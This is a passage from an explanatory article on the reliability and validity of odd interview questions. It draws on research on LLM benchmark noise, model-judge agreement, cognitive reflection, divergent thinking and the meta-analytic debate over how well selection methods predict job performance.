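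Longer benchmarks still have some error. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at a well-known set of programming tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run, so a reported gain of two or three points might be entirely luck. Setting the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero did not remove the variation. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-language model, reports that almost 90% of benchmark results varied by less than one point across three runs. The largest variation, averaging 3.1 points, was on a benchmark with only 100 questions.

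Repeating a benchmark doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of questions. If a model answers 60% of 100 questions correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(.6 × .4 / 100), or about five percentage points, even if the model gives the same answers every time. A benchmark with only one prompt is the extreme case. Fifty drawings can show how well a model draws pelicans on bicycles, but not whether it would do as well with a walrus on a tractor.

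The wording of the prompt can also change the result. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) tested 16 models on advertising ideas. DeepSeek Chat ranked first when the prompt asked for a campaign idea, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when it asked for an unconventional one, although the gaps were small enough that chance may explain the change. Testers should choose the wording, and preferably a few paraphrases, before seeing any answers, and use the same prompts for every model. Otherwise, they could rewrite the prompt until a favourite model succeeds, which gives that model extra attempts.

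### Human graders and model judges

The same advertising study shows how many human judgements an open prompt can require. Bhat and colleagues had 678 people who work in advertising and marketing make 11,012 comparisons between pairs of answers, without knowing which models had written them. The results implied that the top model would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time. A tester would need about 160 independent comparisons of those two models to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference, and far more for models ranked next to each other. The ranking also varied with the graders' nationality, as Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower among Australians and Britons.

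People disagree even when judging simple material. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* cites disagreement of up to 35% between people comparing summaries, and warns that some paid graders secretly use AI to do the grading.

Many testers do this openly and use a model judge, which is cheap and fast. They often defend the judge by citing how often it agrees with people, but this figure can mislead because it includes agreement by chance. If two graders each accept 80% of drawings, they will agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance. If the two graders agree on 85% of the drawings, kappa is (.85 − .68) / (1 − .68), or .53.

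Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges using about 541,000 judgements. On a popular set of human preferences, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of only about .48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it, because 85% agreement would still give a kappa of .78 at the one-in-three chance level they report. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people called ties, and the judges probably did badly on those.

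The kind of question made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of .88 on items with an objectively correct answer and .49 on human preferences, so a tester can trust a model judge more with the tennis puzzle than with the spice rack question. The judges were tested on text with extended reasoning switched off, and newer judges may do better.

A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, almost always repeated its verdict when Norman and colleagues gave it the same pair of answers again. But it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared in both positions. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also distinguishes a judge's agreement with itself from its agreement with people.

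Other judges sometimes give a different verdict when they repeat the same comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority in a quarter of the cases tested. The majority verdict needed 11 repetitions to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which made the test hard, and both models are now old.

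A newer model judge was also inconsistent when grading taste. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* examines Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark that uses a model judge to help decide whether a solution is "tasteful". When the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regraded the same solutions ten times, its verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, fewer than half as many solutions passed.

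Instructions to the judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. In the advertising study, GPT-4o's ranking of models on one task correlated .17 with the human ranking when the instructions described a creative strategist, and .52 when they called for a balance of creativity and craft. Across all three judges, tasks and sets of instructions, the correlations ranged from .04 to .63. They are weak partly because people barely distinguished between the models, and an unreliable human ranking lowers every correlation with it.

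### A minimum procedure

A tester should write a scoring guide before looking at any answers. For the pelican question, the guide might include separate marks for a connected frame, a bird on the saddle and feet that reach the pedals, with another scale for originality. For the spice rack question, it should specify whether a drawer counts. Graded marks are better than a single pass mark, which can turn a trivial difference into a failure. On one Senior SWE-Bench task, a solution of 121 lines passed but would have failed with one more line.

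The tester also needs several questions, the same ones for every candidate. A dozen is a reasonable target if each question is as unreliable as in the example above, and they should differ in more than which animal they ask for. Models should answer each question several times, and the tester should keep all of the answers. Twelve questions with five attempts each give 60 drawings per model, which would nearly always be enough to distinguish a model that succeeds 60% of the time on those questions from one that succeeds 40% of the time. Models with closer success rates would need more drawings.

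Two people should then mark the answers without seeing each other's marks or knowing which model wrote which answer. In an interview, the interviewer knows who the candidate is, but a second person can mark a transcript with the name removed. A model judge can do most of the marking once it agrees with the two people on a sample. Norman and colleagues recommend running the judge at least three times and showing it each pair of answers in both orders.

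The correlation between the two people's marks estimates the reliability of one rater, and the Spearman–Brown formula with *k* = 2 gives the reliability of their average. If the marks correlate .50, the average has a reliability of .67. If they correlate .10, the average's reliability is only .18, and the tester should rewrite the guide before comparing candidates.

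## Comparing odd questions with ability tests in people

Once two raters agree reasonably well on the marks, a researcher can test how the marks relate to general ability. The usual method is to give the same people odd questions and an established ability test, then correlate the scores. If Spearman was right, these correlations matter more than how silly a question sounds.

Psychologists treat tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems and tests of acquired knowledge as measures of intelligence, yet the two usually correlate only about .60 to .70, according to *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (2021). A correlation of .50 with an ability test would therefore be a good result for an odd question.

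### Puzzles from job interviews

In *Puzzle interviews*, Honer, Wright and Sablynski (2007) asked what such interviews measure. Written puzzles are easier to study because no interviewer's judgement affects the score. In *How Does Cognitive Capability and Personality Influence Problem Solving in Coding Interview Puzzles?*, Hidellaarachchi, Baltes and Grundy (2025) gave 40 people working in software and 40 students nine interview-style questions, each with one right answer. For six, participants had to work out what a short program would do or keep track of stored data, such as the contents of a queue after several additions and removals. The other three were number series and short logic problems.

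The ability test was a three-minute exercise that Alan Baddeley published in 1968. It has 64 statements about the order of two letters, such as "A follows B", and the test-taker decides whether each is true. Accuracy on this test correlated .41 with the number of puzzles solved. With 80 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .21 to .58.

The correlation may be a little low because it pools students and professionals, who differed in opposite directions on the two tests. Students solved more of the nine puzzles (5.2, against 3.8 for professionals) but were slightly less accurate on the reasoning test. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of about .49 within the groups. But the reasoning score was crude, because it was the percentage correct among the statements a person attempted. It therefore ignored speed, and guessing would earn about 50%. One professional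 scored 10%, which suggests a misread instruction more than an inability to reason.

Puzzle scores also correlated .39 with conscientiousness, which the researchers measured by asking participants how organized and hard-working they were. Holding conscientiousness constant reduces the correlation between puzzle scores and reasoning from .41 to about .35. Puzzle scores may therefore depend on care as well as reasoning. Participants did the puzzles online without a time limit, so patience could have helped more than it would in an interview.

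The students' lead is harder to explain if the puzzles measure general ability. The students had probably studied queues more recently than the professionals, but they also did better on the three questions that needed no programming. Practice may explain this, since Hidellaarachchi and colleagues adapted the questions from public websites that people use to prepare for interviews.

In a real interview, the score also depends on how well the candidate understands what the interviewer wants. Melchers, Klehe and colleagues put 92 people through a simulated structured interview designed to assess three qualities. Those who were better at working out which qualities the interviewers were looking for got better ratings, even after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability. Odd questions probably leave more room for such guesswork. A candidate asked the manhole question has to guess whether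 the interviewer wants the geometric answer, a list of possibilities or a joke.

### Insight puzzles

Some puzzles seem to require suddenly seeing the problem in a different way. In a typical matchstick problem, the solver has to move one stick to make the Roman numeral equation IV = III + III true. Moving the first stick to the other side of the V gives VI = III + III. In a remote associates problem, the solver looks for a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Spolsky advised interviewers to avoid brainteasers that depend on a flash of insight, and such insight might seem to have little to do with ordinary reasoning.

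Chuderski and Jastrzębski (2018), in *Much Ado About Aha!*, found the opposite. They gave 318 adults 40 insight problems, including matchstick, spatial and mathematical ones, four reasoning tests, and 13 tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Insight and reasoning shared 84.6% of their variance, a correlation of about .92. Working memory predicted 51.8% of the variance in insight problem solving, a correlation of about .72.

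These figures describe abilities estimated from whole sets of problems, with most of the measurement error removed. A score on one matchstick problem would correlate much less strongly with any other measure. Still, the result suggests that solving insight problems depends little on a separate ability. The link with working memory was equally strong whether or not people reported an "aha" experience on solving a problem. It was also about the same at all levels of ability, and differences in age, motivation, anxiety or openness to experience did not explain it.

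Shockley's tennis puzzle suggests why. The quick solution is to notice that every match eliminates one player, so 127 players need 126 matches. A candidate who misses this can still get the answer by adding up the rounds, with 63 matches and one player sitting out, then 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. That takes working memory and some patience. An interviewer who hears only the answer can't tell which method the candidate used, though Shockley timed candidates with a stopwatch, and their times might have indicated it.

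Other psychologists think that a strong working memory can sometimes hinder insight. DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth reported in 2016 that people with more working memory did slightly worse on two matchstick problems that required dropping an assumption, such as that a plus sign has to stay a plus sign. Chuderski and Jastrzębski disputed this in *Working Memory Facilitates Insight Instead of Hindering It* (2017). DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth argued in their reply, *The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators* (2017), that insight draws on both effortful processing and looser association, so the effect of working memory varies with the person and the situation.

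A score from forty problems is much more reliable than a score from two, so the positive correlation deserves more weight as a general result. Individual puzzles could still be exceptions, and an interviewer with one favourite brainteaser wouldn't know whether it was one of them.

### Trick questions

A trick question suggests a wrong answer so strongly that many people never check it. The best-known examples come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that Shane Frederick published in 2005. In the most famous one, test-takers have to work out the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball.

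A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The algebra is easy for most adults once they realize they need it. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) used a version with a drill and a hammer that cost $330 together and differ by $300. The hammer costs $15, which 26% of people answered correctly, while 67% said $30.

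Some trick questions need no calculation. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) gives the example of a runner who passes the person in second place. The runner is now second, though the tempting answer is first. The car wash question, which chatbots failed, works much the same way.

*Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2022) presents a series of meta-analyses of the relationship between these questions and intelligence, the largest of which covered 20,307 people. *Criterion Validity of Cognitive Reflection for Predicting Job Performance and Training Proficiency* (2021), by the same researchers, gives the correlation between cognitive reflection and intelligence as .53.

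The .53 correlation is an estimate with measurement error removed, so a tester would usually see a lower one. In the studies that Otero and colleagues list, reliability ranged from .57 to .71 for the three-question test and from .71 to .82 for longer versions. If the three-question test has a reliability of .65 and the intelligence test .90, the expected correlation is .53 × √(.65 × .90), or about .41. The paper with the runner question mentions a pilot study in which trick questions correlated .45 with another reasoning test, which is close to that estimate.

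Researchers disagree about what else the questions measure. Frederick suggested that they show whether people check an attractive first answer. In the 2022 meta-analysis, Otero and colleagues found no evidence of a separate "reflection" factor. General intelligence and numerical ability together explained 69% of the differences in scores. Intelligence alone would explain about 28%, based on its correlation of .53 with scores, so skill with numbers seems to matter a great deal. The pattern was similar for verbal versions of the test.

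Meyer and colleagues reached a different conclusion after an "adversarial collaboration", in which researchers who disagree design a study together. The team included Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, who had argued that the Cognitive Reflection Test was just a mathematics test, as well as Frederick and Daniel Kahneman. The team gave 4,407 people eight trick questions and eight ordinary mathematics questions from a graduate admissions exam. Scores on the two tests correlated .75, or .88 after correction for measurement error.

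Despite this overlap, the trick questions were better than the mathematics questions at predicting people's beliefs, their choices about risk and delay, and their answers to trick questions with little or no mathematics. The researchers then told people which questions they had got wrong and let them try again, and the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. The new scores were better at predicting numerical skill, but worse at predicting choices about risk and delay and success on the non-mathematical trick questions. This makes sense if the original scores partly reflected whether people noticed their own mistakes, since they were told about them before the second attempt.

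Both groups found that ability explains most of the differences in scores, so their findings are less opposed than they sound. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest claims depend heavily on the correction for measurement error, but their experiment with second attempts is good evidence that something like checking contributes to scores. Response times support this less well. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) cites a correlation of only .18 between the time people take over a trick question and whether they get it right. Perhaps some people see through the trick at once, while others think for a long time and still get it wrong. The same paper notes that people do better on the original three questions when they have seen them before, so an employer who asks about the bat and ball may be measuring whether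 the candidate already knows the question.

Questions with a false premise also test whether someone will doubt what seems obvious, but the evidence about them in people is indirect. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who did well on trick questions were less impressed by "bullshit", meaning grammatical but meaningless sentences full of emotive words. Being impressed by such sentences was also one of the four parts of their own scale of beliefs. However, telling an interviewer that a question makes no sense is harder than rating a sentence as shallow in an anonymous survey, so the answer may depend as much on nerve as on judgement.

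Estimation questions, such as how many piano tuners there are in Seattle, require arithmetic and some knowledge of the world, so answers scored for accuracy would probably correlate with numerical ability. But interviewers mostly grade the conversation, so they could not use that correlation to interpret their own scores.

### Uses for a brick

The psychological tests most like the spice rack question are tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. In the most common version, people list uses for an everyday object, such as a brick.

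Answers can be scored on fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (the number of different categories) and originality. Suppose one person's uses for a brick are "build a wall, build a house, build a shed, build a path, build a barbecue", and another's are "doorstop, bookend, grind it up for red pigment". The first person scores higher on fluency, with five ideas to three, and the second scores higher on flexibility and probably on originality. Researchers measure originality by asking judges to rate the ideas or by counting how few other people had them. Both methods can go wrong if the tester adds up the points, because someone who lists 30 ideas has more chances to hit on a rare one. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, a meta-analysis, discarded 444 of the 1,293 correlations it had collected because of this problem.

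The remaining 849 correlations came from 112 studies of 34,610 people. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation between divergent thinking and intelligence was .25 (confidence interval .21 to .30), so intelligence accounts for only about 6% of the variation in divergent thinking. This correlation is higher than the .17 in an earlier meta-analysis by Kim because of the correction.

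The correlation depended somewhat on how researchers scored the answers. It was .20 when they counted ideas and higher when they rated originality. It was highest, between .31 and .37, when they ran the exercise like a test, told people to be creative and scored originality. Telling people to be creative made no difference unless researchers also scored the answers for originality.

When researchers presented the task as a game, the correlation with intelligence was too small to distinguish from zero. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* offers several possible reasons: people may not try as hard in a game, the games had no time limit, and researchers ran them in quite different ways. An interviewer who introduces a whimsical question as fun might therefore learn less about ability than one who says it counts. But candidates know they are in an interview, so few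 would treat the question as a game.

Divergent thinking correlates more strongly with some specific abilities than with intelligence as a whole. Miroshnik, Forthmann and colleagues (2023) pooled 47 studies with 10,391 participants and found that it correlated .47 with retrieval ability, which is how easily a person brings ideas to mind from memory, and .31 with processing speed. Someone who quickly thinks of twelve uses for a brick may mainly be showing that ideas come to mind easily. This could be useful in a brainstorming meeting, but it is narrower than what most people mean by creativity.

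None of these figures applies directly to a job interview. The participants were 20 years old on average, and only about 16% of the samples were non-student adults. The correlation with intelligence was higher by roughly .10 for each ten years of a sample's average age, so it may be higher among experienced job candidates. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that require a single product, as the spice rack question does. A candidate who proposes one good design has to choose among ideas as well as produce them, and choosing well may depend more on reasoning.

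### Separate ability or noise

A correlation of .25 between a whimsical question and an intelligence test could mean that the question measures something else, such as inventiveness, or that it measures intelligence badly.

Unreliable scores lower the observed correlation between two tests. For studies of divergent thinking that did not report reliability, the 2021 meta-analysis assumed the average of .78, and it assumed .79 for intelligence tests. With values like these, an observed correlation of .20 rises only to about .25 after correction, so unreliable scores can't be the main reason that the figure is low. The correction can be much larger for a single interview question. If its reliability is .25 and that of the intelligence test is .80, an observed correlation of .25 corresponds to a true one of about .56. That would suggest that the question measures intelligence fairly well but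 has to be combined with many similar questions to give a reliable score.

Accounting for measurement error can greatly change the estimated correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking. In 1965, Wallach and Kogan reported a correlation of only .09 in 151 children, and many readers concluded that the two had almost nothing in common. In 2008, Silvia reanalyzed their data with a statistical model that separates what several tests share from the error in each, and found a correlation of .22, which is still low but more than twice the original figure.

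If a question measures a separate ability, its scores should at least agree with scores on similar questions. Suppose two sets of whimsical questions, marked by different people, correlate .60 with each other and .20 with an intelligence test. Both sets then measure something consistent that is mostly not intelligence. If they correlated only .05 with each other, there would be no sign of a shared ability. Even the .60 could come from confidence or talkativeness, so a tester who wants to say the questions measure creativity would need to compare the scores with original work by the same people.

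Range restriction can also lower the correlation. If applicants for an engineering job have intelligence scores only 70% as spread out as the general population's, a correlation of .53 falls to about .40.

A question that nearly everyone answers in the same way is also a poor way to rank most candidates, even though a rare brilliant answer can be informative about the person who gives it. Almost all of Spolsky's candidates put Braille on the spice bottles, and one thought of the drawer. Suppose that one candidate in fifty gives the drawer answer and an interviewer passes only those who do. Even if they were always the most intelligent 2% of candidates, the correlation between passing and intelligence would be only about .35, because the other 98% would all get the same mark.

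### An ability test disguised as a game

Spearman thought psychologists could build grotesque-looking tests that measured general ability well, and some recent tests for job applicants come close to that idea. Ohlms, Melchers and Kanning (2024), in *Can we playfully measure cognitive ability?*, developed a game to measure verbal, numerical and figural ability and gave it to 183 people along with a paper test of the same abilities. Overall scores on the game and the paper test correlated at .51.

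A test with a playful format can still measure ability. But these researchers set out to measure the same abilities as the paper test, and the two sets of scores shared only about 26% of their variance. Some of the unshared variance must come from measurement error. If both tests had a reliability of .80, the corrected correlation would be about .64. The rest may come from the format, for instance because regular players find any game easier to learn. An interviewer who makes up an odd question has done none of this design work, and so has less reason to expect a correlation of .51.

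Participants also consistently preferred the paper test to the game, although men and people with more experience of video games viewed it more favourably than others did. An employer could not rely on this game to please applicants or to measure the same thing as the paper test.

### How much one question can tell an interviewer

The correlations for insight puzzles, trick questions and divergent thinking estimate how strongly people's scores would correlate without measurement error, but interviewers have only a few imperfect marks. The table converts these estimates into the correlation an interviewer could expect to see between odd questions and a good intelligence or reasoning test with a reliability of .90. It assumes that a single odd question has a reliability of .25, as in the earlier examples, and that twelve together therefore have a reliability of .80.

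| Kind of question | Estimated correlation without measurement error | Expected with one question | Expected with twelve questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight puzzles | .92 | .44 | .78 |
| Trick questions | .53 | .25 | .45 |
| Open prompts, such as uses for a brick | .25 | .12 | .21 |

The order of the rows is more trustworthy than the distances between them. The figure for insight puzzles comes from one study, while the other two are averages from many studies that used different tests. The insight-puzzle figure would probably fall if other researchers tried different puzzles, especially given the dispute about working memory. The coding puzzles, with an observed correlation of .41 for nine questions, fit somewhere near the trick questions, although most of the coding puzzles also tested programming knowledge.

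Adding questions improves a test made of puzzles much more than one made of open prompts. A dozen varied puzzles with right answers could make a decent, if unusual, test of reasoning, provided the candidates hadn't seen them before. Whimsical prompts would still reveal little about general ability, even if a test included a dozen of them. They might be a good measure of how readily someone produces ideas, and an employer who wants that quality should score the answers for it and not describe the prompts as an intelligence test.

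## Comparing odd questions with job performance in people

An employer doesn't need to know what a question measures if people who answer it well go on to do the job better. The best-known evidence that odd questions don't predict job performance is Laszlo Bock's remark, in his June 2013 interview with Bryant, that brainteasers are "a complete waste of time" and "don't predict anything". Bock was Google's head of personnel and presumably had data that outsiders lacked.

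### What Google reported

Bock said that Google compared the scores from tens of thousands of interviews with how the people it hired later performed, to find out whether anyone at the company was especially good at hiring. It found "zero relationship", except for one interviewer who saw candidates only for a very specialized field in which he was the world's leading expert. This finding is separate from Bock's remark about brainteasers. It concerned interview scores in general, and he didn't say that the analysis separated brainteasers from other questions.

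Bock brought up brainteasers later, when Bryant asked what else Google had learned. He gave no number of candidates, correlation or measure of performance, and he didn't say how interviewers had scored the answers. His two examples, the number of golf balls that fit in an airplane and the number of gas stations in Manhattan, are estimation questions. The Next Web (2013) reported his remarks alongside puzzles with right answers, such as measuring nine minutes with a four-minute and a seven-minute hourglass. Bock may have meant such puzzles as well as estimation questions.

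Range restriction could also explain much of the "zero relationship". Suppose a firm gives each applicant two interviews, and each score correlates .30 with job performance but not with the other score. The firm adds the scores and hires the top 5% of applicants. Among those hired, the correlation between either score and performance falls to about .06, because anyone hired despite a poor score in one interview must have done extremely well in the other, which predicts performance equally well. Google may have corrected for this, but Bock didn't mention it. The same problem affects his statement that grades and test scores were worthless except for new graduates, for whom they were slightly useful, because Google used to ask every applicant for both and probably hired few people with low ones.

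The remark still deserves some weight, because Google had far more data than most employers and no obvious reason to criticize its own questions. But without the figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the correlation was zero among applicants or only small among the people hired.

PsyPost's *Narcissism and sadism predict likelihood of using 'brainteaser' questions* also describes the effectiveness of brainteasers as unclear, and the main reviews of selection methods don't give a figure for them. A lack of evidence that brainteasers work is different from evidence that they don't, but the two are easy to confuse when a study is small. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reports that studies of how well a test predicts performance usually included only 40 to 70 employees. If a puzzle's true correlation with performance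 were .16, a study of 55 people could easily find anything from −.11 to .41. A company that tested its favourite puzzle on 55 employees and found no correlation with performance would therefore have learned very little.

### Figures for other ways of hiring

Researchers have much better evidence about job-relevant tests. Schmidt and Hunter summarized 85 years of research on 19 selection methods, and their figures became the standard reference. In 2022, a team led by Paul Sackett argued that many of those figures were too high. Their follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares the old and new estimates.

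| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Range covering the middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| General ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 |

Each estimate is a correlation with overall job performance, usually measured by supervisors' ratings. The researchers corrected for disagreement between supervisors and, where they thought it justified, for range restriction. The estimates therefore describe how well a method should work among applicants, and they are higher than the correlations in the original studies.

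Job-relevant tests hold the top three places in the 2022 column, which supports Wernimont and Campbell's advice to collect samples of behaviour. However, results vary widely around these averages. Structured interviews vary so much that a poor one may predict performance worse than an average ability test. Sackett and colleagues suggest that part of the variation comes from design quality, since some employers take shortcuts.

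Work samples and job knowledge tests don't suit untrained recruits, and structured interviews take too long for a first screening of thousands of applicants. An ability test is cheap and ready to use, so it can still be a sensible choice in those cases despite its lower correlation with job performance.

The gap between .42 and .19 can't be attributed to job-related questions alone, because an unstructured interview may lack both job-related questions and a common scoring guide. Brainteasers with a common scoring guide might predict performance better than the average unstructured interview, while odd questions without one might predict it less well. A fair test of the odd content would compare puzzles with job-related questions in equally structured interviews.

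### Why the estimates fell

The main argument for lowering the figures concerns the correction for range restriction. Researchers evaluate a selection method in two ways. In a predictive study, they test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. In a concurrent study, they test existing employees and compare the scores with their current performance.

Range restriction can be severe in a predictive study if the employer used the test to choose whom to hire. It is usually mild in a concurrent study, which tests current workers, because the employer hired them by some other method. Sackett's team showed that the restriction becomes large only if that method correlates at about .70 or more with the test being studied, and different kinds of selection method almost always correlate below .50.

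Earlier researchers rarely knew how much range restriction there was in each study, so they estimated it from the studies that reported it and applied the same correction to all of them. The studies that reported it were generally predictive, but about 80% of all the studies were concurrent, so the correction was too large for most of them.

The size of the correction depends on how much more varied applicants are than employees. If *r* is the correlation among employees and *S* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores, the simplest formula for the correlation among applicants is

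*rS* / √(1 + *r*²(*S*² − 1)).

With *S* = 1, the formula leaves the correlation unchanged. With *S* = 1.5, it turns .31 into about .44.

Excessive correction for range restriction doesn't explain every drop in the table. Schmidt and Hunter noted that they had no way to make this correction for work samples and job knowledge tests, so it can't have inflated those figures. Sackett and colleagues say that newer data also changed some of the conclusions. The newer data probably account for much of the drop in the figure for work samples from .54 to .33, the largest in the table.

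### The dispute over ability tests

The figure for ability tests is the most disputed, and it matters most here because odd questions are supposed to work by measuring ability. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) replied that range restriction affects concurrent studies too. Poor performers leave, good ones get promoted, and people move to jobs that suit them, which can make the remaining employees more alike. Ones and Viswesvaran also objected that Sackett's team had assumed the restriction was small without measuring it.

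Most of these data come from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service gave to workers in hundreds of jobs. John Hunter pooled the workers from all those jobs to estimate the spread of applicants' scores, and found that the pooled scores were about 50% more spread out than those in a typical job. Ones and Viswesvaran would accept reducing his estimate by 10%, because people who apply for a particular job vary less than the whole workforce.

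In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues repeated Hunter's analysis on a newer set of about 38,000 workers. With the 10% reduction, applicants' scores were only 6% more spread out than employees'. A separate reanalysis of the older data by Salgado and Moscoso implies about 16%. Applying the formula above to the uncorrected .31 gives .33 with the 6% figure and .35 with the 16% figure. Hunter's figure gives .40 with the reduction or .44 without it. Ones and Viswesvaran prefer a method that accounts for selection on several qualities at once and gives still higher figures.

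The reply also cites a 1984 review of cognitive ability tests that separated results by type of study. The average correlation with performance was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and .26 in predictive studies where the employer used them to hire. We would expect this order if using a test to hire people causes most of the restriction. The evidence favours Sackett's team on the general point that one correction can't suit every study. It is less clear that ability tests need no correction at all, which is the assumption behind the .31. Sackett's team argues that leaving a figure uncorrected is the cautious choice when the restriction is unknown, but Ones and Viswesvaran object that a deliberately cautious estimate is biased.

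Newer data give a lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation between ability and job performance was .16 before corrections and .22 after. Sackett and colleagues suggest the correlation is lower because fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so supervisors' ratings depend more on cooperation and less on technical skill.

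Ones and Viswesvaran doubted an early version of this result. They argued that ability should matter more now because modern work is more complex. They also suspected that many recent studies were designed to show that some new test improved on ability tests, and so might make ability look weak. Sackett's team compared studies that had looked for such an improvement with studies that hadn't, and found no difference. Kulikowski argued in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that downgrading ability tests was premature. In 2025, he and five other researchers, including Ones and Viswesvaran, wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

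Part of the disagreement is about what counts as performance. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite US Army research in which ability correlated .65 with soldiers' general proficiency but only .15 with ratings by supervisors and peers. Soldiers in the same research programme did tasks such as fixing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step. Most people try their hardest when they are watched for a short time, whereas a supervisor's rating reflects months of ordinary effort. An interview puzzle is also a short task under observation, so it may be better at predicting what people can do than what they usually do.

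Murphy (2023), in *Interpreting validity evidence*, thinks it is misguided to look for the single best method. Employers nearly always combine several methods, and the best combination for one firm may be a poor choice for another, even if the job titles are identical, because one may care mostly about technical skill and the other about helpfulness.

### An indirect estimate for puzzles

Without good direct evidence, a researcher can estimate how well a puzzle test predicts job performance from its correlation with general ability. Suppose the test correlates .50 with ability, and ability correlates .31 with performance. If ability is the only thing connecting the puzzles to performance, their correlation with performance is .50 × .31, or about .16. With the newer figure of .22 for ability, the result is .11. With Schmidt and Hunter's .51, it is .26, which is still well below the estimate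 for structured interviews in either column of the table.

The estimate of .16 depends almost entirely on the assumption that ability is the only link between puzzle scores and job performance. Correlations of .50 and .31 are mathematically compatible with a puzzle validity anywhere between about −.67 and .98. Values near those limits are implausible, but moderate departures from .16 are not. In the study of coding puzzles by Hidellaarachchi and colleagues, scores correlated positively with conscientiousness as well as reasoning, and conscientious people tend to do somewhat better at work, which would raise the puzzle's validity. If a puzzle mainly rewards calm under pressure or practice with puzzles, its validity might be higher or lower depending on whether the job rewards those things too.

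Both correlations must also apply to the same people and the same sort of job, so a figure from the general population may be too high for a selected group of applicants. The estimate also depends on which outcome the employer cares about. Ability correlated .65 with technical proficiency as the Army measured it, so the same puzzle test would have an estimated validity of about .33 for that outcome.

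The next table applies this method to the three kinds of odd question whose correlations with ability were estimated earlier. The lower number in each range is based on a correlation of .22 between ability and performance, and the higher number on .31.

| Kind of question | Estimated validity with one question | Estimated validity with twelve questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insight puzzles | .10 to .14 | .17 to .24 |
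| Trick questions | .06 to .08 | .10 to .14 |
| Open prompts, such as uses for a brick | .03 to .04 | .05 to .07 |

The U.S. Department of Labor's rule of thumb is that a correlation with job performance below .11 is unlikely to be useful. The correlation for a single question of any kind is around or below that level, unless the question measures something valuable besides ability. Twelve good insight puzzles might predict job performance about as well as an average unstructured interview. But an employer with time to ask twelve puzzles could give an ability test instead, and would then know what it was measuring.

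A test's benefit to an employer is proportional to its validity, meaning its correlation with job performance, and not to the square of that correlation. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* (Oh and Le, 2024) makes this point in a related dispute. A test with a validity of .40 is twice as valuable as one with .20, even though it accounts for four times as much of the variation in performance. A validity of .16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation, but that percentage understates the test's value.

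Schmidt and Hunter calculate the gain in output per person hired by multiplying the test's validity, the average score of those hired (in standard deviations above the applicants' mean), and the standard deviation of output. They put the standard deviation of output at 48% of average output for professional and managerial jobs. If a firm hires the top 30% of applicants, who score about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, a puzzle test with a validity of .16 would raise average output by about 9% compared with hiring at random, and a structured interview with a validity of .42 would raise it by about 23%. The 48% is an old estimate, and the calculation assumes that a test predicts output as well as it predicts supervisors' ratings, so the comparison between the two tests is more reliable than either percentage.

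### Trick questions and creative tasks

Trick questions are the only kind of odd question for which researchers have pooled direct evidence. In their 2021 meta-analysis of the Cognitive Reflection Test and similar tests, Otero and colleagues combined seven samples totaling 1,508 people. Scores correlated .28 with job performance, or .31 after correcting for errors in measuring performance. The corrected correlation equals the revised figure for general ability tests and is much higher than the indirect estimate.

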